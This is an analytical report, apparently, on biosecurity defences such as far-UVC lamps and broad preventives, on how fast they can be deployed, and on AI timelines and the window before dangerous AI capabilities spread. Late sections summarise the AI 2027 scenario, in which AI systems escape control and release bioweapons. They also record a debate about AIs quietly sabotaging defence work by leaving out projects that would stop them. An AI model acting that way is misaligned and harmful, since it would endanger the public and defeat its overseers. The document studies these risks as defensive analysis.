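Let R0 be the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody has any protection. If f is the share of transmission that happens in protected spaces, and e is the reduction there, the number falls to

R = R0(1 − f × e)

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, which requires f to exceed (1 − 1/R0)/e. An e of 75 percent is close to the results in Philadelphia and Lima.

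| R0 | f needed if e is 75% | f needed if e is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 35% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 89% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 79% |
| 6 | Impossible | 88% |

It would be hard to cover even 70 percent of infections by treating offices, schools and shops. In models of influenza, about 30 percent of infections commonly occur at home, so f would reach 70 percent only if every other space were treated. With R0 = 3 and e = 75 percent, R would then be 3 × (1 − 0.525), or about 1.4, and the epidemic would still grow.

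But f is a share of transmission, so it can rise faster than the share of buildings protected. More infection spreads per square metre in a bus, a bar or a waiting room than in a warehouse, so equipping crowded places first would bring most of the benefit early. A measure that leaves R above 1 still helps. If protected spaces account for 40 percent of transmission, R falls from 3 to 2.1, and one case leads to 86 new cases in the sixth round of infection instead of 729. That gives other defences time to arrive, if they're ready.

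### Combining measures

If different measures act independently, their effects multiply. Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund launched in June 2026, bases its strategy on this. It wants to develop both air cleaning and broad preventives, which are shots, sprays or pills that work against many respiratory viruses at once. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026), the fund's launch essay, argues that neither would be enough alone. It estimates from the uptake of existing vaccines that about 60 percent of people would take a preventive. For buildings, it uses fire sprinklers as a benchmark and estimates that about 40 percent of American commercial property has them.

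With those numbers and R0 = 3, the formula gives:

| Measures | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air covering 40% of transmission, e = 75% | 3 × 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Preventive with 60% uptake, 90% effective | 3 × 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Both | 3 × 0.46 × 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Both, with a preventive that is 75% effective | 3 × 0.55 × 0.70 | 1.16 |

The combination only just brings R below 1. If the preventive were 75 percent effective, which is Intercept's goal, R would be 1.16 and another measure would be needed. Respirators that cut the remaining transmission by a fifth would lower R to 0.92. The sprinkler benchmark may also be generous, since fire reports imply that only about 20 percent of fires outside homes are in places with sprinklers. The calculation also treats the preventive as stopping people from passing on a virus, whereas Intercept's goal concerns symptoms.

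Two measures in the same room give much less protection than this multiplication suggests, because both remove the same germs. A second $500 lamp in the 30-square-metre room would raise e from 77 to 87 percent, while the same lamp in the untreated room next door would raise it from zero to 77 percent. Owners with a limited budget therefore get more protection by spreading equipment across rooms and adding a second measure only where it covers something the first misses, such as a respirator for a nurse leaning over a patient.

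### Open questions about effect and safety

The biggest uncertainty is how much these devices reduce illness in buildings that people come and go from. In a March 2025 article in Works in Progress, an employee of the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity wrote that far-UVC had promising laboratory results but lacked compelling real-world data. There is only a little more real-world evidence for older types of ultraviolet lamp. Researchers in South Australia put them in the common areas of care homes and reported in 2025 that their main comparison showed no significant difference in respiratory infections, though a longer-term analysis found about 12 percent fewer. One plausible explanation for the modest result is that residents' bedrooms had no lamps, so f was low. If so, partial coverage may usually produce similarly modest results.

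The evidence on far-UVC's safety for skin and eyes is fairly reassuring, provided that the lamp emits little light outside the safe band. Far-UVC lamps also emit small amounts of light at longer wavelengths, which penetrate further into tissue. Ivanova and colleagues, cited in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Information*, found that purer 222-nanometre light did not cause detectable levels of the main kind of DNA damage in laboratory-grown skin, even at high and repeated doses. Excimerlight is selling "filter-free" lamps in North America. A safety study of one lamp may not apply to another, so buyers need measurements of the specific lamp. Nobody has data on people who have spent decades under far-UVC lamps.

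Ozone is a more awkward problem. Far-UVC splits some oxygen molecules, which then form ozone, a lung irritant. Ozone also reacts with chemicals from paint, cleaning products and people's skin to make harmful fine particles. Supporters say the amounts are small and that ventilation or filters can remove much of the pollution. Hospitals and airports, which would probably be early customers, tend to have good ventilation already. But ozone would build up most in stuffy rooms, which would also gain most from a lamp. Pairing each lamp with some ventilation or a filter would help, at extra cost. Researchers still disagree about how much pollution lamps cause in real rooms.

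Glycol vapour raises the question of whether it is safe to inhale, because people must breathe it for it to work. Stage crews have inhaled theatrical fog for years, and some have complained of irritated throats and lungs, though at higher concentrations than disinfection should need. A few weeks' exposure may be an easy risk to accept in a severe pandemic, but a school wanting to use the vapour every winter would need much better evidence that it is safe.

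Far-UVC also lacks an obvious authority to settle these questions. Lamps don't need a drug regulator's approval, so anyone can buy one, but nobody officially endorses them either. According to an article in Works in Progress, no company will pay for expensive trials when competitors could use a good result for free. Chlorination once had a similar problem, and a court ruling gave cities the verdict they wanted. Engineers can use ASHRAE's Standard 241 to calculate how much clean air lamps and filters provide, but the standard doesn't estimate how many colds they would prevent in a school.

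### Roadmaps and money

Blueprint Biosecurity is trying to produce the missing evidence on far-UVC. Its plan, published as a preprint on 10 March 2025, is modelled on the stages of a drug trial. Researchers would measure the dose that real rooms need and fill the gaps on biological and chemical effects, then run cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole buildings or groups at random. The Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) describes the plan as a roadmap for officials and industry. Cautious institutions would probably wait for the trial results, which come last, before deciding whether to buy. Blueprint is small for such a task. Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity* reports that it has grown from four employees in 2023 to about 16 staff, has received about $1.85 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and spent $3.1 million in 2024. It also worked on vapours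 and respirators that year.

The American government is funding more elaborate systems, which measure the air continuously and respond with extra ventilation or disinfection. Its health research agency, ARPA-H, runs the programme, called BREATHE, and describes it in *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) puts the government's spending on such technology at $150 million. One team, at Washington University in St. Louis, wants to cut respiratory illness by 25 percent with a system that detects germs and cleans the air. WashU's *Disrupting infectious diseases* (2025) quotes the team's leader calling the sensor "nothing short of a moonshot". A sensor could save energy by running the cleaning only when needed, but it is another device to prove, buy and maintain, and a lamp on a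 timer would be quicker to install.

AI companies have become important funders. Intercept's backers include Stripe, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication. The fund plans to take at least two preventives through early clinical trials and to support research on large-scale filters and ultraviolet light. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that covers biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people. The foundation expects to put $25 billion into resilience and disease research "in the years ahead". Zaremba names protective equipment and indoor air cleaning among the priorities, but does not say what share of the money these will get, or when. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also mentions respiratory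 protection and clean air only in general terms, and gives much more detail on scientists' access to AI models.

All of this is research money. If Intercept spent its entire $500 million on $500 lamps, it could treat 30 million square metres, or about 0.3 percent of American commercial floor space. Large-scale installation depends on building owners and tenants. AInauten's news summary *Stripe, Anthropic and OpenAI are backing an effort to stop respiratory infections* reports that Intercept hopes to recruit a network of buyers that includes JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Meta. It also mentions experts' doubts that the budget matches the goal.

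Large employers are a sensible place to start, because they pay for sick leave and so could recover the cost, as the mill owners did with sprinklers. If four people share the 30-square-metre room and each misses three working days a year with respiratory infections, at $300 a day, their absences cost the employer $3,600 a year. A lamp that prevented a tenth of those absences would save $360 a year and pay for itself in about 17 months, while one that prevented a hundredth would wear out long before it paid for itself. Nobody yet knows which of those fractions is closer to the truth.

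## How much time AI development leaves

Building owners can reasonably wait for trial results before buying far-UVC lamps if they have many years to spare. Toner's adaptation buffer, the time between clear warning of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability, is one way to estimate how long they have. For AI that helps beginners make known viruses, the buffer began in early 2025 and may already have ended.

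### Why a dangerous capability spreads

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the most advanced model costs more to train each year, so only a few companies can build it and a government can keep track of them. But once a model has a particular capability, such as helping a beginner make smallpox, training another model with that capability gets cheaper every year. For example, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

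If costs keep falling tenfold every two years, then

years until an attacker can afford it = 2 × log₁₀(first cost / attacker's budget)

In a hypothetical example, a group with $100,000 could afford to train a capability that first cost $100 million after six years. In practice the wait is much shorter, because attackers don't have to train a model themselves and can download one as soon as a developer with a bigger budget publishes it. For most purposes, the buffer therefore ends when an open-weight model has the capability.

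Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner is arguing against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards. Toner accepts their account of the danger but thinks enforcing such a regime indefinitely would be invasive and would fail anyway. Toner thinks governments should instead use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare for it, for example by stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner claims no expertise in biosecurity and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

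### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

The length of the buffer is the sum of two periods:

buffer = warning before the first capable model + lag until an open model matches it

Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time. Companies can extend the lag by keeping new models private for a while, as most leading developers already do. Forecasters can extend the warning by predicting specific capabilities earlier. Toner welcomes uplift trials, in which developers measure how much a model helps people with tasks involved in making biological weapons. With a warning of six months and a lag of seven, defenders have 13 months. An extra month of either is equally useful, as long as somebody acts on the warning.

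Toner doubts that this would be enough if AI advances very quickly. Societies might then face several new kinds of attack, economic upheaval and the possible loss of control over AI systems, all within a few years. In that case, Toner says, "I don't particularly like our chances." A buffer can also disappear without warning if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much more capable.

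Bernardi and colleagues place defences in a chain of events. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Companies can change what they build and whom they give it to. Everything society does later in the chain is adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an engineered virus, a supplier's refusal to make dangerous DNA is avoidance. Clean air in the building where somebody releases the virus is a defence against the first infections, and respirators that slow the epidemic afterwards are a remedy.

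The risks at these three points multiply, so halving each one would cut the expected damage to an eighth, and a physical defence does not have to stop every attack alone. But the *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence on how well most resilience measures work, and defenders would have to use part of the buffer to find out.

### How far open models trail

*Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, a gap in scores similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of the lag in cyberattack skills. A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used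 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK government institute, August 2026 | Cyberattack | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6–7 months |
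| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, probably because developers can train or tune their models on public questions. The private figure is therefore the better guide to real work. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so the figure also fits the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

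The need for powerful hardware adds little to the time before attackers can use a capable model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer were a year or less behind the best models, and attackers can rent more powerful machines in the meantime.

Even software defenders, who can send out a fix in hours, have trouble with intervals this short, and makers of ventilation equipment can't respond that fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

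### The warning about biology

None of the estimates in the table measures skill in biology, so the buffer for biological weapons has to be dated separately. Toner dates the start of the warning to early 2025, citing OpenAI's February 2025 safety report for its Deep Research tool, which described the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give such help, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July.

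If a private model first had the capability in July 2025, open models trailing by 4 to 10 months would have matched it between November 2025 and May 2026. Counted from February 2025, the buffer would have lasted 9 to 15 months and would now be over. If the 2025 models fell short and a private model first had the capability in July 2026, open models with the same lag would match it between November 2026 and May 2027.

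The true date may be later. A company that says it cannot rule something out has not shown that it happens, and an open developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. A person who knows what to do must still obtain materials and work with them successfully. But nobody announces when an open model reaches that threshold, so defenders should probably plan as if this buffer has at most a few months left, whatever they believe about AI in general.

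### Forecasts of general ability

Most capability timelines are forecasts of when AI will outperform people at research or at all work. That timing matters for defences because it affects how many new dangers arrive and how close together, including attacks that no one has tried before. But these forecasts don't show when a beginner could make a known virus with AI's help, which may require a far less capable AI than one that replaces scientists.

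The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

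Their main reason was an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's findings that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

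Faster progress shortens the warning in particular. A test that gives a year's warning of a capability at the old pace would give six months if the pace doubled. The effect on the lag depends on who speeds up. If open developers also doubled their pace, they would close a gap of the same size in half the time, but if only the leading companies sped up, the lag would lengthen.

Forecasts of AI development have moved a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported hardly any further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, then gave less than a 4 percent chance to the rate of acceleration that they inferred from METR's work three months later.

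Others expect a longer wait. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

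Recent evidence supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone, including AI researchers, had expected slower progress. Expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics did worst. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. However, 18 months is a short test, and forecasters who were right about that period could still be wrong about 2035.

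Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. That seems right for most of the economy. It is less reassuring about attacks, since a small group can use a new model without a procurement committee or a retrained workforce, while physical defences need both. If institutions change as slowly as they expect, this will slow defenders more than attackers, which may be why they call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

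### Setting the window against the rollout

The adoption curve from the start of this reference gives a rough comparison. A defence that goes from 10 to 90 percent coverage multiplies the ratio of protected to unprotected by 81, from 1/9 to 9. If it starts at 1 percent, where the ratio is 1/99, then after t years

coverage/(1 − coverage) = (1/99) × 81^(t/T)

where T is the 10-to-90 time. Take a window of two years. With T = 10, the ratio grows by 81^0.2, or 2.41 times, and coverage reaches 2.4 percent. With T = 2, the ratio grows 81 times and coverage reaches 45 percent.

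| 10-to-90 time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 45% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 years | 2.4% | 5.5% | 45% | Over 99% |
| 10 years | 1.5% | 2.4% | 8% | 75% |
| 27.5 years | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 7% |

The difference between short and long timelines matters most for defences that spread at middling speed. A defence that takes ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of people would reach 2.4 percent by the end of 2028 and 75 percent by about the end of 2039, thirteen years into the calculation and just before Erdil's median date. One that takes 27.5 years, the median in Greene and colleagues' data, would reach only 7 percent by then, so even Erdil's timeline wouldn't give it time to reach most people.

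To get from 1 to 50 percent inside the window, a defence needs a 10-to-90 time slightly shorter than the window. To reach 90 percent, it needs a 10-to-90 time of about two-thirds of the window. For a one-year window, that is about eight months, which few of the rollouts in earlier sections achieved. The American stockpile took about eleven months to refill with respirators, and the British gas mask factory took twenty months to supply the country. A government that started either programme when a company first released a dangerous model would probably finish after open models had caught up.

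Deploying a defence to some people in advance helps a great deal. A defence with a 10-to-90 time of ten years that already covers 20 percent of people would cover 38 percent after two years, but if it started from 1 percent, it would cover only 2.4 percent. The slow early stage of deployment is also the cheapest to do in advance, because few units have to be made while engineers work out how to install them.

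The logistic curve is a poor guide to emergencies, where one buyer can order the whole quantity at once. Britain's garden shelters, for example, went from zero to about 90 percent of the order in 16 months. A determined government can therefore deploy mass-produced defences faster than the table shows. Ducts and pipes would be harder because they need skilled workers in every building.

### Attempts to buy time

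Some AI developers now say they should go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the accompanying announcement that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

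Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks while its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Better security also helps defenders, because a thief who published a stolen model would end its buffer at once.

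Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Lifland calculates that this would delay AI capable of fully automating AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

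Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that it is worth 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers it hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop the car.

On the coverage curve, growth is fastest at the halfway point, where coverage rises by (ln 81)/(4T) a year, or 55 percentage points when T is two years. At that rate, a delay of 126 days would add at most 19 points of coverage, and a delay of three days less than half a point. For a technology that spreads at the median pace, 126 days would add at most 1.4 points. A short pause could therefore help a mask programme that is already under way, but would do almost nothing for a rule on new buildings.

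A slowdown at the leading companies also has no effect on models that other people already have. If open developers did not join in, a given capability might reach the public on the same date as before but appear in private models later, which would shorten the warning. Open developers who train their models on the outputs of leading models would slow down too, which would reduce this effect. Lifland's group wants a pause followed by an international agreement, because it thinks that making AI safe will take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter. Building-by-building defences also need years, and no waiting period now on offer is that long.

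### When a late defence still helps

A defence that takes twenty years to deploy can still be useful against a capability that spreads in six months. Attacks become easier when the buffer ends, but an attack may come much later or never. If the chance of a serious attack is 5 percent in each year after the capability becomes widely available, the chance of getting through the first ten years without one is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A defence that arrived ten years late would then probably be in place before the first attack, and it would protect people in every year after that. Filters and respirators would also become obsolete more slowly than the Arctic radar line did, because they work against new germs too.

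A defence can help before it reaches everyone. For example, treating the most crowded places first can slow an epidemic. AI may also speed up the manufacture and installation of defences, so future deployment could be faster than in the past.

These arguments weaken as attempts become more frequent. If the chance of an attack is 20 percent each year, the chance of going ten years without one is only 11 percent, and a slow defence would almost certainly not be ready for the first attack. The case for starting one now therefore depends heavily on how often people will try, which nobody has estimated well.

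## Whether AI can speed up physical deployment

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in July 2025 that if AI makes attacks easier, it may also make defences quicker to build. He was replying to the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, AI systems that have escaped human control cover open land with factories and solar panels within about three months. In mid-2030 they release a dozen biological weapons in major cities, wait until almost everyone is infected, and trigger them with a chemical spray.

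### A second AI to install the lamps

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI vast new powers while everybody else's defences stay about the same, even though scientists in the scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that anyone who assumes AI will transform industry has to assume it for defenders too, so if the strongest AI can fill fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes and agrees that many of these measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today.

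Buterin estimates that several measures together could cut the transmission of airborne diseases 10 to 20 times. Cleaner air would cut it fourfold, tests that immediately show people they are infected, so they can isolate, would cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives 18, which Buterin thinks would stop even measles. Researchers usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would only just be enough at the top of that range.

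It also assumes that nearly everyone is covered. In the formula for clean air, R = R0(1 − f × e), f is the share of transmission the measure applies to and e is the fraction by which it cuts that transmission. A fourfold cut means e is 75 percent. If the measure applies to only half of transmission, R falls by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.75), or 1.6.

| Measure | Reduction at full coverage | Reduction at half coverage |
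|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Immediate testing | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Stronger immune defences | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| All three | 18 times | 2.9 times |

At half coverage, the measures would almost stop a virus with an R0 of 3 but do little against measles. The estimate therefore depends on coverage.

Buterin wants these measures to make a biological attack by a superintelligent AI likely to fail at least partly, which might deter an AI that already has a strong position and a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that they would win a biological war with such an AI. Even the more limited aim depends on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without all answering to the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

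Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on what governments buy in the next few years. He expects software developers to defend against hacking by using powerful AI to find and remove bugs before they release their code. To counter mass persuasion, he proposes less centralised media and personal AI systems that act in their users' interests.

### Replies from the scenario's side

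Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong the next day. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that a trustworthy rival AI could deploy countermeasures quickly enough against any particular attack, but doubted that such a rival would exist. Kokotajlo pictured the leading companies absorbing, partnering with or squashing their competitors in 2028, though the published scenario did not spell this out. Kokotajlo also thought a rival six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find an attack that the defenders had missed. Kokotajlo was more hopeful about a gap of under three months, but thought that making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a careful company by longer than that.

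Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered that six months might not matter, since both a takeover and a broad programme of physical infrastructure would take years. That is a good reply if the attacker needs factories and drones, but a weaker one if the threat is a virus, which spreads without infrastructure. Davidson also saw this as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project, since a second developer could supply the defences if projects stayed separate.

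Another commenter pointed out that the defences would come from the same AI systems that people feared. If a lamp or vaccine could stop a takeover, those systems could fail to develop it or develop a poor version. Davidson thought this would be risky for the AIs, because a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what a missing project proves, and that an AI could fund a lot of impressive defence work while leaving out only the projects that would stop it. But Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on defences.

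Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubted that defenders would act early even where nobody was sabotaging them. He noted that after the COVID-19 pandemic, governments neither shut down risky virus research nor invested massively in defences. Managers of the American respirator stockpile left it unfilled for a decade after the 2009 pandemic, which supports his doubt.

Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario running to about 2035, including a page on the defences people would start building now. Testing a proposal by working through a scenario like this is called "scenario scrutiny", a term Lawfare explains in its introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. A forum user wrote an alternative, *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, in which a frightening event leads governments to regulate superintelligence heavily and almost ban it.

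The two sides have since come closer on timing. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the aim is to have the world ready when superintelligence arrives. Buterin had written that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. During a ten-year delay, a defence that takes ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent coverage could go from 1 percent to about 45 percent.

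Other critics doubt the whole strategy of staying ahead through defence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that fear of retaliation will not restrain a suicidal terrorist, so defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. They think some weapons, including biological ones, are much easier to build than to defend against. They would rather build the means to halt AI development, though they accept that faster defences could avoid some of the risks.

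### What AI has shortened so far

AI has helped most with research. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to choose biological targets and design drugs, took about 18 months to find a candidate drug for a lung-scarring disease, a step that usually takes several years. In June 2025, about six years after the project began, researchers published the results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients, and the large trials were still to come.

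Protein designers have made similar progress. Also in June 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported that its AI had designed antibodies for 52 targets. It said that it had tested at most 20 designs per target in the laboratory and found at least one that attached for half of the targets. An antibody that attaches to a virus in the laboratory must still be shown to be safe and useful in people.

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took only days of the 327 that passed before British regulators authorised one, so designing it ten times faster would have saved less than a week. Trials of lamps have a similar limit, because researchers testing whether lamps prevent winter infections in schools have to wait for winter.

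Officials have started to use AI in authorisation too. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, which summarises and compares documents. CNN reported the next month that some employees had found it citing studies that did not exist, so reviewers have to check its work. After the January 2025 fires, local governments in Los Angeles turned to software that checks plans against building codes before officials review them. Such tools cut reading time, but not the time an application waits for a decision. ASHRAE finished its infection standard in about six months in 2023 without relying on AI, mainly because its board set a deadline.

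*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, gives the best recent figures for manufacturing. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant was making trial cars eight months after construction began. An American company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. These times depend on contractors, suppliers and permits, and achieving them did not require advanced AI. Britain took a similar time in 1936 and early 1937 to turn an idle cotton mill into a gas mask factory.

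Robots are not yet installing much. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because the robots can't do much useful work. Industrial arms are far more useful, and companies made about 570,000 of them that year, but at current rates annual production takes about eight years to double.

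Denain and Rivière also found that the first part to run out if demand for humanoid robots surged would be the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else buys any. If demand began to surge at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

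They also collected figures on how fast output grew after sudden increases in demand. American and European production of artillery shells had been flat, but grew by a factor of 1.7 a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American production of synthetic rubber grew by a factor of 4.65 a year in the Second World War. At those rates, makers of far-UVC lamps would take 1.5 to 4.3 years to raise their output tenfold.

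### How much time a faster stage saves

If the deployment stages follow one another, then

new time = sum of (stage time / speed-up)

A hypothetical defence needs two years for research, two for authorisation, two for manufacture and four for installation, or ten years in all. If AI made research ten times faster and manufacture twice as fast, the total would fall to 2/10 + 2 + 2/2 + 4 = 7.2 years.

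| Change | Total time (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Research 10 times faster, manufacture 2 times faster | 7.2 |
| Research and manufacture take no time at all | 6 |
| Authorisation and installation 2 times faster | 7 |
| Everything 10 times faster | 1 |

Doubling the speed of the two slowest-changing stages saves slightly more time than speeding up research tenfold and manufacturing twofold combined. Buterin's vision of lamps in every building by 2030 would require something like the scenario in the last row, in which AI speeds up officials and installers as much as scientists.

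Overlapping the stages changes the result. If a buyer pays for manufacture while regulators are still reviewing the product, the two stages take as long as the slower one:

new time = research + the longer of (authorisation, manufacture) + installation

Without AI, this takes 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 years, so a willing buyer alone saves two years. With the same gains from AI, it takes 0.2 + 2 + 4 = 6.2 years. Faster manufacture now saves no time, because the finished goods wait for approval.

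The formula also leaves out the wait for funding, which was the longest delay for many defences. Most building owners never paid for sprinklers, and faster research or manufacture would not have changed that unless it also made sprinklers much cheaper. AI could help indirectly by lowering prices. A lamp that costs $100 instead of $500 pays for itself in a fifth of the time, so more owners would buy it.

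### Whether institutions set the pace

Many people who doubt that AI will speed up deployment say that institutions are the obstacle, not technology. Far-UVC lamps are a good test of this claim. American commercial buildings would need 300 million of them, which would take 300,000 working years to install if each electrician fitted four a day for 250 days a year. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, so an eighth of them could finish in three years without robots. The lamps would also have to be manufactured, but the main reason nobody is installing them on this scale is that building owners have not decided to buy them and lack the trial results that might persuade them.

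In an emergency the claim is mostly wrong. The supply of steel sheet limited how fast Britain could produce garden shelters, and factory capacity limited American respirator production in 2020. Suppose approval takes one month, manufacture eleven and delivery one. Doubling the speed of manufacture would cut the total from 13 months to 7.5, a saving of over 40 percent. In the ten-year example, the same gain would save only one year.

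AI is therefore likely to help most after a government has decided to act and is waiting for goods. Defences that need pipes or ducts would gain from robots even in ordinary times, because skilled labour makes up much of their cost.

### Machines that build machines

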